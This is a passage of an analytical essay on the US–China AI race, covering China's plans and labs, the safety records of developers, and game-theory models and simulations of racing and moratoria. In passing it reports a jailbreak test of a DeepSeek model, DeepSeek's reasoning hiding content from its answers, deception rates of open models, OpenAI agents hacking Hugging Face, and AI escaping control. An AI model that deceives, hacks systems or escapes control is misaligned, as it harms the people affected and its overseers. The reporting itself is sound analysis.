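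The paper is also vague about what a lead is. Anthropic measures it in months of model capability, but its two scenarios also differ in military power, exports and everyday use of AI, and a country could be ahead in one and behind in another. The paper never explains how long a lead would be enough or how America would know that it could safely stop extending it, so there would always be a reason to seek a longer one.

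The vagueness matters because better models may not give a country more power. According to ChinAI, Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and Ding thinks the Chinese army makes poorer use of commercial technology than the American one. If he is right, America could still be ahead with models no better than China's, and Amodei was wrong to think that parity would favour Beijing. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a few months' difference between models matters little, and the side effects of export controls matter more.

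He also mocks Amodei for moving his forecast for transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028. That isn't quite fair, since a forecast that it will arrive by 2028 is consistent with the earlier dates. And Firefox's repairs suggest that some abilities spread in weeks, because the work is entirely in software. Ding's history is a better guide to factories and armies than to hacking. One of his readers complained that he barely considers the possibility of AI improving itself, which is his real disagreement with Anthropic.

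Trying to make a lead permanent could also frighten the other side into acting early. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which measures one country takes to protect itself look like threats to its neighbour, which responds in kind. Anthropic hopes for an "overwhelming AI advantage" that keeps growing. If Chinese leaders believed this was coming, they might sabotage American data centres, as Katzke and Futerman feared, or move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best chips. Amodei himself worries that countries could disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works, which might make a crisis less stable.

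Anthropic replies that American restraint wouldn't reassure Beijing. Chhabra told senators that China's Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and isn't interested in coexistence. He argued in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race", and a close race does have its own dangers, including the haste that Anthropic describes. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic also expects America's advantage to deter aggression, but deterrence works less well against a country that thinks waiting will leave it helpless.

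The best way to make a lead less frightening is to limit its purpose. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that the aim was to keep China from military dominance, and that China should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine. The 2028 paper proposes talks on AI safety and predicts they will go best while America is far ahead. But Ding warns that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder, above all if governments want to use the chips to verify an agreement. The more America cuts China off from its chips, the more of China's AI will run on Chinese chips, and America will have no say over what monitoring devices those chips contain.

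## What China's government and laboratories are aiming for

Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Anthropic disagree about a lot, but they all treat China as a competitor that will keep developing advanced AI whatever America does. This is premise 3 of the argument for building first. It is easier to check than most claims about superintelligence because China's government publishes its technology plans and the heads of its AI companies have talked about theirs.

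### The government's plans

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal alone doesn't show whether China wanted to build AI smarter than people or only to lead in AI as a country might lead in cars or solar panels.

Later documents are more specific. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces the "AI+ Initiative" to the government's 2024 work report. The initiative aims to use AI in every sector of the economy, and the government defines AI as a general-purpose technology. Transformer compares the initiative to the 2015 "Internet+" plan and finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. Its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change. China's main economic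 planning body, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that it is the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since America restricted chip exports. The first policy chapters in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, cover traditional industries, new industries and services. German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing practical uses of AI instead of concentrating only on the frontier. The other main theme is technological self-reliance. Caixin Global's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025) reports that export controls have pushed Huawei and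 Cambricon to develop chips faster.

The plan also covers frontier research. The government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer considers cautious wording. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the phrase may not refer to a machine that matches people. The government also wants research on new model architectures and core algorithms, according to AI News' *China’s five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). Arcesati argues in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology and is betting heavily on it, including on humanoid robots.

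China's army wants AI too. Janes reports that the plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, emphasising AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. An army can buy all of these without anyone building AGI, and the Pentagon has been buying them too. Its budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI* describes Chinese strategists who admire American military AI and talk more about catching up than about overtaking. According to the paper, American successes make them anxious and lead to more ambitious Chinese plans. If so, America's effort to stay ahead is partly speeding China up.

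### The laboratories' aims

Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, which puts their goals closer to those of OpenAI and Anthropic than to those of their own government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want it, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective.

Chinese laboratories have much less money than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. In 2025 private investment in AI was about $286 billion in America and $12 billion in China. High estimates of Chinese government spending on AI that year are around $56 billion, which would bring the Chinese total to less than a quarter of American private investment.

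Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most American laboratories expect to get there largely by training bigger language models on more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for AGI research in Beijing, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that true AGI will need a body to interact with the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, such as its factories and its data about particular sectors.

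It also suits a country short of advanced chips. A laboratory without enough chips for an enormous training run will look for another method. Some of China's apparent restraint may therefore result from export controls, and might disappear if its companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

In America, too, the government's aims differ from those of the companies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning the race as having the world run on American technology. Judged by the same standard as China's government, the American government hasn't consistently been racing to superintelligence either. American companies have been, and their government has let them. China's government could let DeepSeek do so too, without writing AGI into a plan.

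For premise 3, whether Beijing would stop its companies matters more than whether it has a project of its own. It certainly could stop them. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for months in 2023. According to a Reuters report cited by Amadori and colleagues, Chinese authorities have also warned leading AI figures not to travel to America, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets.

China has also put other goals ahead of AI progress. When Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing turned them down to protect its own chip industry. It has also publicised court rulings that make it harder for employers to replace workers with AI, which reduces what companies will pay for the technology. China would have done neither if it were desperate to reach superintelligence in two years. But it might well have refused the chips if it expected the contest to last twenty years, so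 the refusal is better evidence of its timetable than of how much it wants to win.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The essay, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, was circulating by 2025 and became a chapter of a book on AI the following year. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost everyone who describes this one is American or connected with America. The existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

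He finds it plausible that superintelligent AI will one day let the leading country keep its lead indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. But he disputes that China is already acting on this idea.

He calls the fiction dangerous because it could provoke the race it describes. Samm Sacks saw a mild version of this at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

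Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that officials in the same government don't agree on what they are competing for. Some want superintelligence and a permanent advantage, while others think that goal is far-fetched and want to stay ahead in an important but ordinary technology. Both groups may support the same policies, which makes it hard for a rival to tell which aim the policies serve. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of how destructive the weapons were.

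Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke give more evidence from China in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article for The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close and thought the current approach was promising but probably not enough to reach it. When Zhipu and DeepSeek produced models that matched Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting the use of AI even harder. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

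Several facts count against them. Amadori and colleagues mention an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics. The travel warnings suggest that Beijing considers its researchers' knowledge a matter of national security. Even Rendall and colleagues, who agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh, cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Published plans are also poor evidence about secret ones, as Roosevelt's speeches did not disclose the Manhattan Project.

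Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, announced the trillion yuan, which is about half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. A secret project would still need an enormous number of chips, and China is short of them. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power. Kong and Li describe a national computing network, but the government has also been trying to give small companies more access to computing power, which is the opposite of what a state preparing a sprint would do. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

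The best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that China is not racing to build superintelligence is that its government encourages companies to publish their models' weights. A government that expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would be unlikely to let its laboratories give their best work to rivals. But this evidence could weaken quickly. Publishing is attractive to laboratories that are behind, because they gain users and goodwill and have no lead to lose. If Chinese laboratories took the lead and stopped publishing, or if the government began merging them, it would seem much more likely that China was racing.

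So premise 3 is true of some Chinese companies, which are trying to build AGI with a fraction of the American budget. It was not evidently true of the Chinese state by the autumn of 2026. Nobody has shown whether Beijing would agree to stop, because nobody had seriously tested its willingness before the talks that began that September. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the competition with China isn't a race and that a race wouldn't be worth running. The second claim could be true even if China did start to race.

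### How careful Chinese developers are

A rival that isn't in a hurry may still be dangerous if it is careless. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, which the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in September 2025. When testers used a well-known jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

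The gap is too large to explain away, but it is limited evidence because it concerns one company's model, now more than a year old, and reflects whether the model helps criminals rather than whether its developers can control it. Refusals also matter less for a model with published weights, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to stop refusing. Publishing the weights may therefore help criminals more than the weak safeguards do.

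The figure for published evaluations has a similar limit, since a laboratory could run tests and keep the results to itself. Outsiders cannot check whether the ten that published nothing ran any. American laboratories are more open about their tests, but that does not mean they can control their systems. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into the company Hugging Face. Much is known about that attack because OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on it, which a Chinese company might not have been allowed to do.

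Some people worry that Chinese censorship will teach models to deceive. One audit found that DeepSeek's model often included politically sensitive material in its private reasoning and then left it out of its answer. This is a kind of concealment, though American models also withhold things they know, such as recipes for drugs. In a comparison of open models, Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%, while two open models from OpenAI had rates of 47% and 59%. The OpenAI models were older and far from the company's best, so the comparison doesn't show that Chinese models are more honest, but it also doesn't support the idea that censorship has made them unusually deceptive.

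China regulates AI more than American lobbyists have tended to admit. It requires security assessments for public chatbots, and the State Council has been working on a general AI law since 2023. In 2024, a resolution by the Party leadership proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for governing AI worldwide. Much Chinese regulation, such as the rule against mentioning Tiananmen Square, protects the Party from criticism rather than preventing an AI takeover. But officials can already delay a chatbot for political reasons, and they could use the same power to address safety concerns.

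Chinese scientists have given warnings like those of their Western colleagues. In 2024 a group of scientists from China and the West, including Yao, met in Beijing and issued a statement comparing the coordination needed on AI to the coordination that averted catastrophe during the Cold War. They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

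A sceptic can reply that a country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint, and that Beijing might forget those calls if it took the lead. This suspicion is reasonable about speeches and action plans, but less convincing about rules that have already delayed Chinese companies. America has made China's sincerity harder to test by restricting trade with one of the main Chinese AI institutes, and the international network of safety institutes has left out Chinese institutions.

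### Whether a Chinese lead would be much worse

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both think a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. This is premise 4, and the case for it begins with the fact that China's government already watches its citizens closely, punishes dissent, and has used biometric surveillance against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. No election, independent court or free press can force it to stop, and Anthropic fears that AI would also free the government from relying on people who might refuse orders.

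A less familiar argument against one-party rule is aimed at people who care about the very long term. Over the last few centuries, many societies have come to take the interests of women, minorities and animals more seriously, usually because somebody was free to say that accepted opinion was wrong. If one party fixed its values in place forever, that process might end. Most people might live comfortably under such a regime and still miss a much better future. This is not an objection to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of it and is a liberal democracy.

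A monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in America too, as Rendall and colleagues point out. "Better us than China" assumes that "us" means the American public, when it might mean a president, a chief executive and a few engineers. People in other countries may not feel that "us" includes them at all. In Gallup's worldwide polling, both America and China have negative net approval ratings.

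China's government might also become less repressive if no one could challenge it, because it represses people partly out of fear of losing power. But entrenched dictatorships have rarely done so, and freedom to complain is worth less when complaints can't change anything.

On balance the first case is stronger, at least judging by the two political systems as they are now. America still has institutions that could prevent a dictatorship, while China already has one. But an American win would only make dictatorship less likely, and how much less depends on how well American institutions would survive superintelligence. Someone who expects them to last a year should care much less about who wins than someone who expects them to last a century.

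### If nobody can control it

All this assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. If a superintelligence escapes, the political system of the country that built it hardly matters afterwards, though that political system may affect how likely an escape is.

The Communist Party has an unusually strong motive to prevent the creation of an AI that it can't control. It has spent decades suppressing anything that might rival its power, and such an AI would be the most serious rival it had ever faced. On this argument, people who distrust the Party's motives should be more confident that it will keep AI under tight control. But authoritarian governments are often the last to learn of their own mistakes. At Chernobyl, officials had reasons to hide problems from their superiors. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and tell the newspapers, whereas a worried engineer in China could safely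 report a danger only to superiors, and only if they wanted to know. Most research on misalignment has also come from the West. And since American companies are ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, leaving little time for caution.

To show how these judgements fit together, the table uses an invented scale on which a future led by America scores 100, extinction scores 0 and a future led by China falls somewhere in between. It gives the chance of China losing control at which a Chinese lead would be as good, on average, as an American one. "None" means that an American lead would be better even if China were certain to keep control.

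| Chance that America loses control | Chinese-led future worth 80 | Worth 50 | Worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | None |
| 30% | 12.5% | None | None |
| 60% | 50% | 20% | None |
| 90% | 87.5% | 80% | 50% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should prefer an American lead in every column, however careful China is. At 90%, a modest difference in care outweighs a large difference in politics. If a Chinese-led future is worth half as much as an American one, a Chinese lead would be as good a bet if it lowered the risk to 80%. Few people who have studied the two countries' laboratories would claim that China's are that much more careful today, so the table isn't a reason to prefer a Chinese lead. But it shows that a doomer who helps to build AI because of China should be at least as interested in which country is more careful as in which is freer.

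Anyone who considers permanent dictatorship worse than extinction would give a Chinese-led future a value below zero, and every cell would then read "None". In that case, a higher chance that China loses control would count in favour of letting it win, a conclusion few people who fear dictatorship would accept.

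## Models and simulations of a two-country race

A country deciding whether to race has to weigh the danger of racing against the harm of letting its rival win. It may also be able to seek an agreement. The following example compares all three options, using illustrative numbers.

Our success is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the rival's success is worth *r*, a value between 0 and 1. If we race, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, and if catastrophe is avoided, we have a 70% chance of winning. If we abstain, the rival builds AI alone, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. Under an agreement, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5%, and each side is equally likely to lead.

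| Value of the rival's success | Race: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3*r*) | Abstain: 0.8*r* | Agree: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.679 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Someone who thinks the rival's success would be half as good as ours should race, but someone who thinks it would be 90% as good should abstain, because racing adds ten percentage points of risk for little gain. The two could agree on every technical question and disagree only about the rival's government.

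If the rival keeps its word, the agreement is better than racing unless *r* is below about 0.06. Now suppose the rival might cheat, and that cheating would leave us where we would have been if we had abstained. At *r* = 0.5, the agreement is still better as long as the chance of cheating is below about 38%. At *r* = 0.2, that chance must be below 9%. The people who most fear the rival's success therefore have the most reason to insist on strict verification.

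### How much safety a lead can buy

The example treats the risks as fixed, but in a real race they depend on how careful each side decides to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, so more caution always slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40% chance of working and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

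A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0. The value 1 − *e* has the same role as *r* in the first example.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

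*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the follower would cut its own safety to just under 0.3 and win, because it prefers a 30% chance of success to a defeat worth nothing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could still overtake by accepting a safety level of 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. But it now values the leader's success at 0.5, and that success has a 40% chance of happening, so staying behind is also worth 0.2 and overtaking gains it nothing.

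Aschenbrenner and Anthropic are right, then, that a large lead can allow more safety, but doubling the follower's enmity cancels out a doubling of the lead. Suppose export controls increase America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If they also raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the level of safety America can maintain stays at 0.4. If they raise enmity to 1, that level falls to 0.3 and the race becomes more dangerous. The more the follower fears the leader's victory, the less safety the leader can maintain, so an American government that promises to dominate China gives up some of the safety that its lead could have allowed.

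Nobody knows how to convert a real lead into these units, because nobody knows how much delay safety requires. If making AI completely safe took two extra years, a six-month lead, which is a common estimate of America's, would be a Δ of 0.25. If it took only six extra months, the same lead would be enough for complete safety, regardless of the follower's enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when more teams compete and when they know less about one another. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

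| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer. The average gap in capability between first and second is a third of the possible range with two teams and a sixth with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

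Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals can make teams less careful. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to give up safety, whereas teams that know nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Arms inspections could still help, because every team in the model is building AI and can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. If countries can also choose not to build, each needs to know whether the other is building. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

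### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a treaty to hold back has to punish cheating. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either will settle for a rabbit if he expects the other to wander off. In this kind of race, a treaty mainly needs to reassure each side that the other will hold back.

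Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which game two equal countries are playing. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a probability *x* of still being first, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

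(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival holds back. If the cost is higher than that, mutual restraint is stable. For example, suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 4, and a country that holds back alone has a 30% chance of being first. Our payoffs are:

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
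| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| Only we accelerate | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 5 |

When the cost of accelerating is 1, accelerating is always better. When it is 2, we do better by holding back if the rival does. The switch happens at 1.2 because coming first is worth 6 more than coming second, and accelerating raises our chance of coming first by only 20 percentage points. Even a very large prize may therefore not justify racing if racing adds little to the chance of winning it.

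In both columns, we should accelerate if the rival does. That result depends on the assumption that one country racing creates all the danger, so a second country racing adds none. In the first example, two racing countries were more dangerous than one, so holding back could be the better choice even if the rival raced. Abraham and colleagues recognise that changing this assumption would change the game.

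Another version of the game lasts many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and AI earns money in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and careful development pays better along the way. But haste may well pay better, since companies earn money by releasing models early. If each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, and a country accelerating alone earns an extra 0.5 per round, the shared cost would have to exceed 5.7 for mutual restraint to be stable, compared with 1.2 in the single-round game. The 5.7 figure comes from the paper's formula for countries that choose one strategy and keep to it.

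Each country could also threaten to resume racing if the other cheats. This deters cheating only if countries can detect it before the cheater has AGI. Root (2026), also at RAND, suggests in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks that build up over time, including misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

### How likely doom has to be

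*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, replies to the argument that deterrence can't work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons. The post quotes Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. Ash argues that building a superintelligence would be the same act as using it, so a country that had held back couldn't retaliate, and concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

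In the philosopher's model, the payoff is zero if neither country builds. A country that builds alone gains a prize *W* if it keeps control and suffers a loss *D* if it doesn't. If the other country is holding back, building has a lower expected payoff than not building when the chance of losing control is higher than *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if *D* equals *W*, 10% if *D* is nine times *W*, and 1% if *D* is 99 times *W*.

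This formula doesn't include the harm of losing to the rival, so fear of China can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does raise how confident a country must be that the other will hold back before it can safely do the same. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk of doom is 20%, and each country would have an even chance of winning a race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it sees at least a 44% chance that the other will too. If losing is five times as bad as that, the threshold rises to 71%.

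One reader objected that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, since the winner could use the universe's resources as it liked. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would save them from old age. Either view raises the threshold. If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing and the risk is very small, both sides may even prefer a race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it is close to the accelerationist position. Better verification wouldn't persuade someone who holds that view, because they wouldn't want the treaty even if everyone obeyed it.

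### A moratorium out of self-interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. Critics replied that stopping would be too risky for any country. The American Enterprise Institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

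*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium could serve each country's interests. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology if it raced, and no chance if it paused. If the winner keeps control, it receives a payoff of 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If not, both states suffer a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1. Each state's chance of winning depends on both states' choices, the gap in their capabilities, and how uncertain the technology is.

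Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes, or "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the trailing state races.

The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with little uncertainty. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

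| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of winning | Equal states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.35 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

Between equal states, a mutual pause becomes stable once losing control of AI is about 1.6 times as bad as winning the race is good. That threshold isn't high for anyone who takes extinction seriously. Pausing while the rival keeps racing makes sense only if the ratio is above 8.9. In the wide range between these ratios, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to pause too.

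A country with a lead becomes willing to pause alone, but the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing during the pause. The follower accepts the danger of racing unless the harm from losing control is above 3.6. Anthropic's hope that a lead would allow a safer pace therefore addresses only the leader's behavior. If America were well ahead and decided to be careful, it would still need to worry about whether China feared losing control enough to be careful too.

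Mutual restraint is easier when winning is worth less. When the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a stable mutual pause between equally matched states falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology has almost the same effect, because neither state can be confident that it would win by racing.

The word "moratorium" is slightly misleading, since one side still wins when both pause. In the model, pausing removes all the danger, and its only drawback is lost speed against the rival. In reality, years of delay would also postpone AI's benefits, and it might never become safe to continue. A riskier race is also a faster one in the model. If the risk of racing is 30% instead of 15%, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals falls to about 0.6, but the threshold for pausing alone rises to about 21. In practice, neglecting safety could give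 a government much less extra speed than it does in the model.

Roussel and colleagues admit other simplifications. In their model, each state chooses once, knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is, and acts as a single decision-maker. A real president has to win elections and may care more about the next four years than about the nation's long-term interest. The model also leaves out the difficulty of checking whether the other side has paused.

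Roussel and colleagues think governments don't yet fear loss of control enough for much of this to apply, but that the fear is growing. Their evidence includes open letters by scientists, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was safe, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. They also cite Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked. Most of the evidence comes from the West, but a mutual pause would require the Chinese government to share the fear. Two of the researchers work for the institute that published the call for a ban, so they aren't disinterested. Their preprint had not been peer reviewed.

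### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Players in a role-playing game can invent moves that a modeller did not think to put into equations. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe what happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the standard format, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort among branches of AI. It can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys "radically transformative AI", the most advanced kind in the game, another roll determines whether it is safe, and safety research improves the odds.

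Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included students and staff from AI companies, insurers and think tanks. At least 39 games included someone who worked on AI or AI governance, or was training to. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. None took place in China, although eight were fully remote.

Races often ended with several teams reaching transformative AI on the last turn. Each team then made its own safety roll, and the story ended badly if any roll failed. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams also stole one another's research, so a careful leader could discover at the end that its rival had the same technology. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories.

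Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them. Company teams spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it as the end approached. Facilitators almost always reminded a team about to deploy transformative AI that it could wait, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

Some teams paused before anyone reached AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. Good endings almost always required cooperation between rivals. The games therefore suggest that restraint is easier to arrange before AGI is close. They give little support to Aschenbrenner's hope that a country would race to the last stage and then use its lead to work on safety.

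### Why the facilitators minded a Chinese win less

The three facilitators live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that let Western countries keep governing themselves.

One reason was that people playing China tended to give priority to aligned AI, so when China won, the players had often made the risk of misalignment as low as they could. The other reason was that the facilitators had seen war undo serious safety efforts when the losing side attacked rather than live under its enemy's values. They concluded that losing a race but keeping one's independence would be far better than a global catastrophe.

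In this section's first example, a guarantee of independence would raise the value of the rival's success, and if that value rose from 0.5 to 0.9, abstaining would become better than racing. The same guarantee would also help whichever side was ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lowering the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 0.1 would let a leader with a lead of only 0.1 take full safety precautions.

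The winner might break its promise once nobody could stop it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the promise would be credible only if the AI systems contained technical safeguards and inspectors checked that developers had built them in. These inspections would require each country to open its most secret project to its main rival.

### What players can and can't show

The games are good at revealing moves that simple models leave out. None of the equations above allows the follower to bomb the leader or steal its work, and none includes an American election after which the new president abandons the previous one's agreements. All of these happened in the games. The games don't show how likely such events are, because the facilitators chose the rules and judged the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also relied mainly on the facilitators' memories, and the facilitators had filled in their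 standard report form after only 17 of the 43 games.

The finding that no team delayed deployment is striking because many players knew the dangers well. But a game ends after a few hours, so a team that waits on the last turn may lose, and a catastrophe caused by a bad dice roll hurts no one. Real leaders would have more to fear from a catastrophe and might have years to reconsider. They would also face pressures that a game can't reproduce, such as investors who want their money back or generals who insist that the enemy is about to strike.

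The evidence about China is weaker still. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, and many felt more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The careful Chinese government in these games therefore largely reflects how Western players imagined it. Games in which Chinese and American officials played their own sides would give better evidence, though the officials would have good reason to hide what their governments would do.

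## The 2026 proposal to slow the frontier and the Trump–Xi talks

Players of the game Intelligence Rising rarely waited once transformative AI was within reach. In September 2026, the heads of several real AI laboratories said they wanted to slow down.

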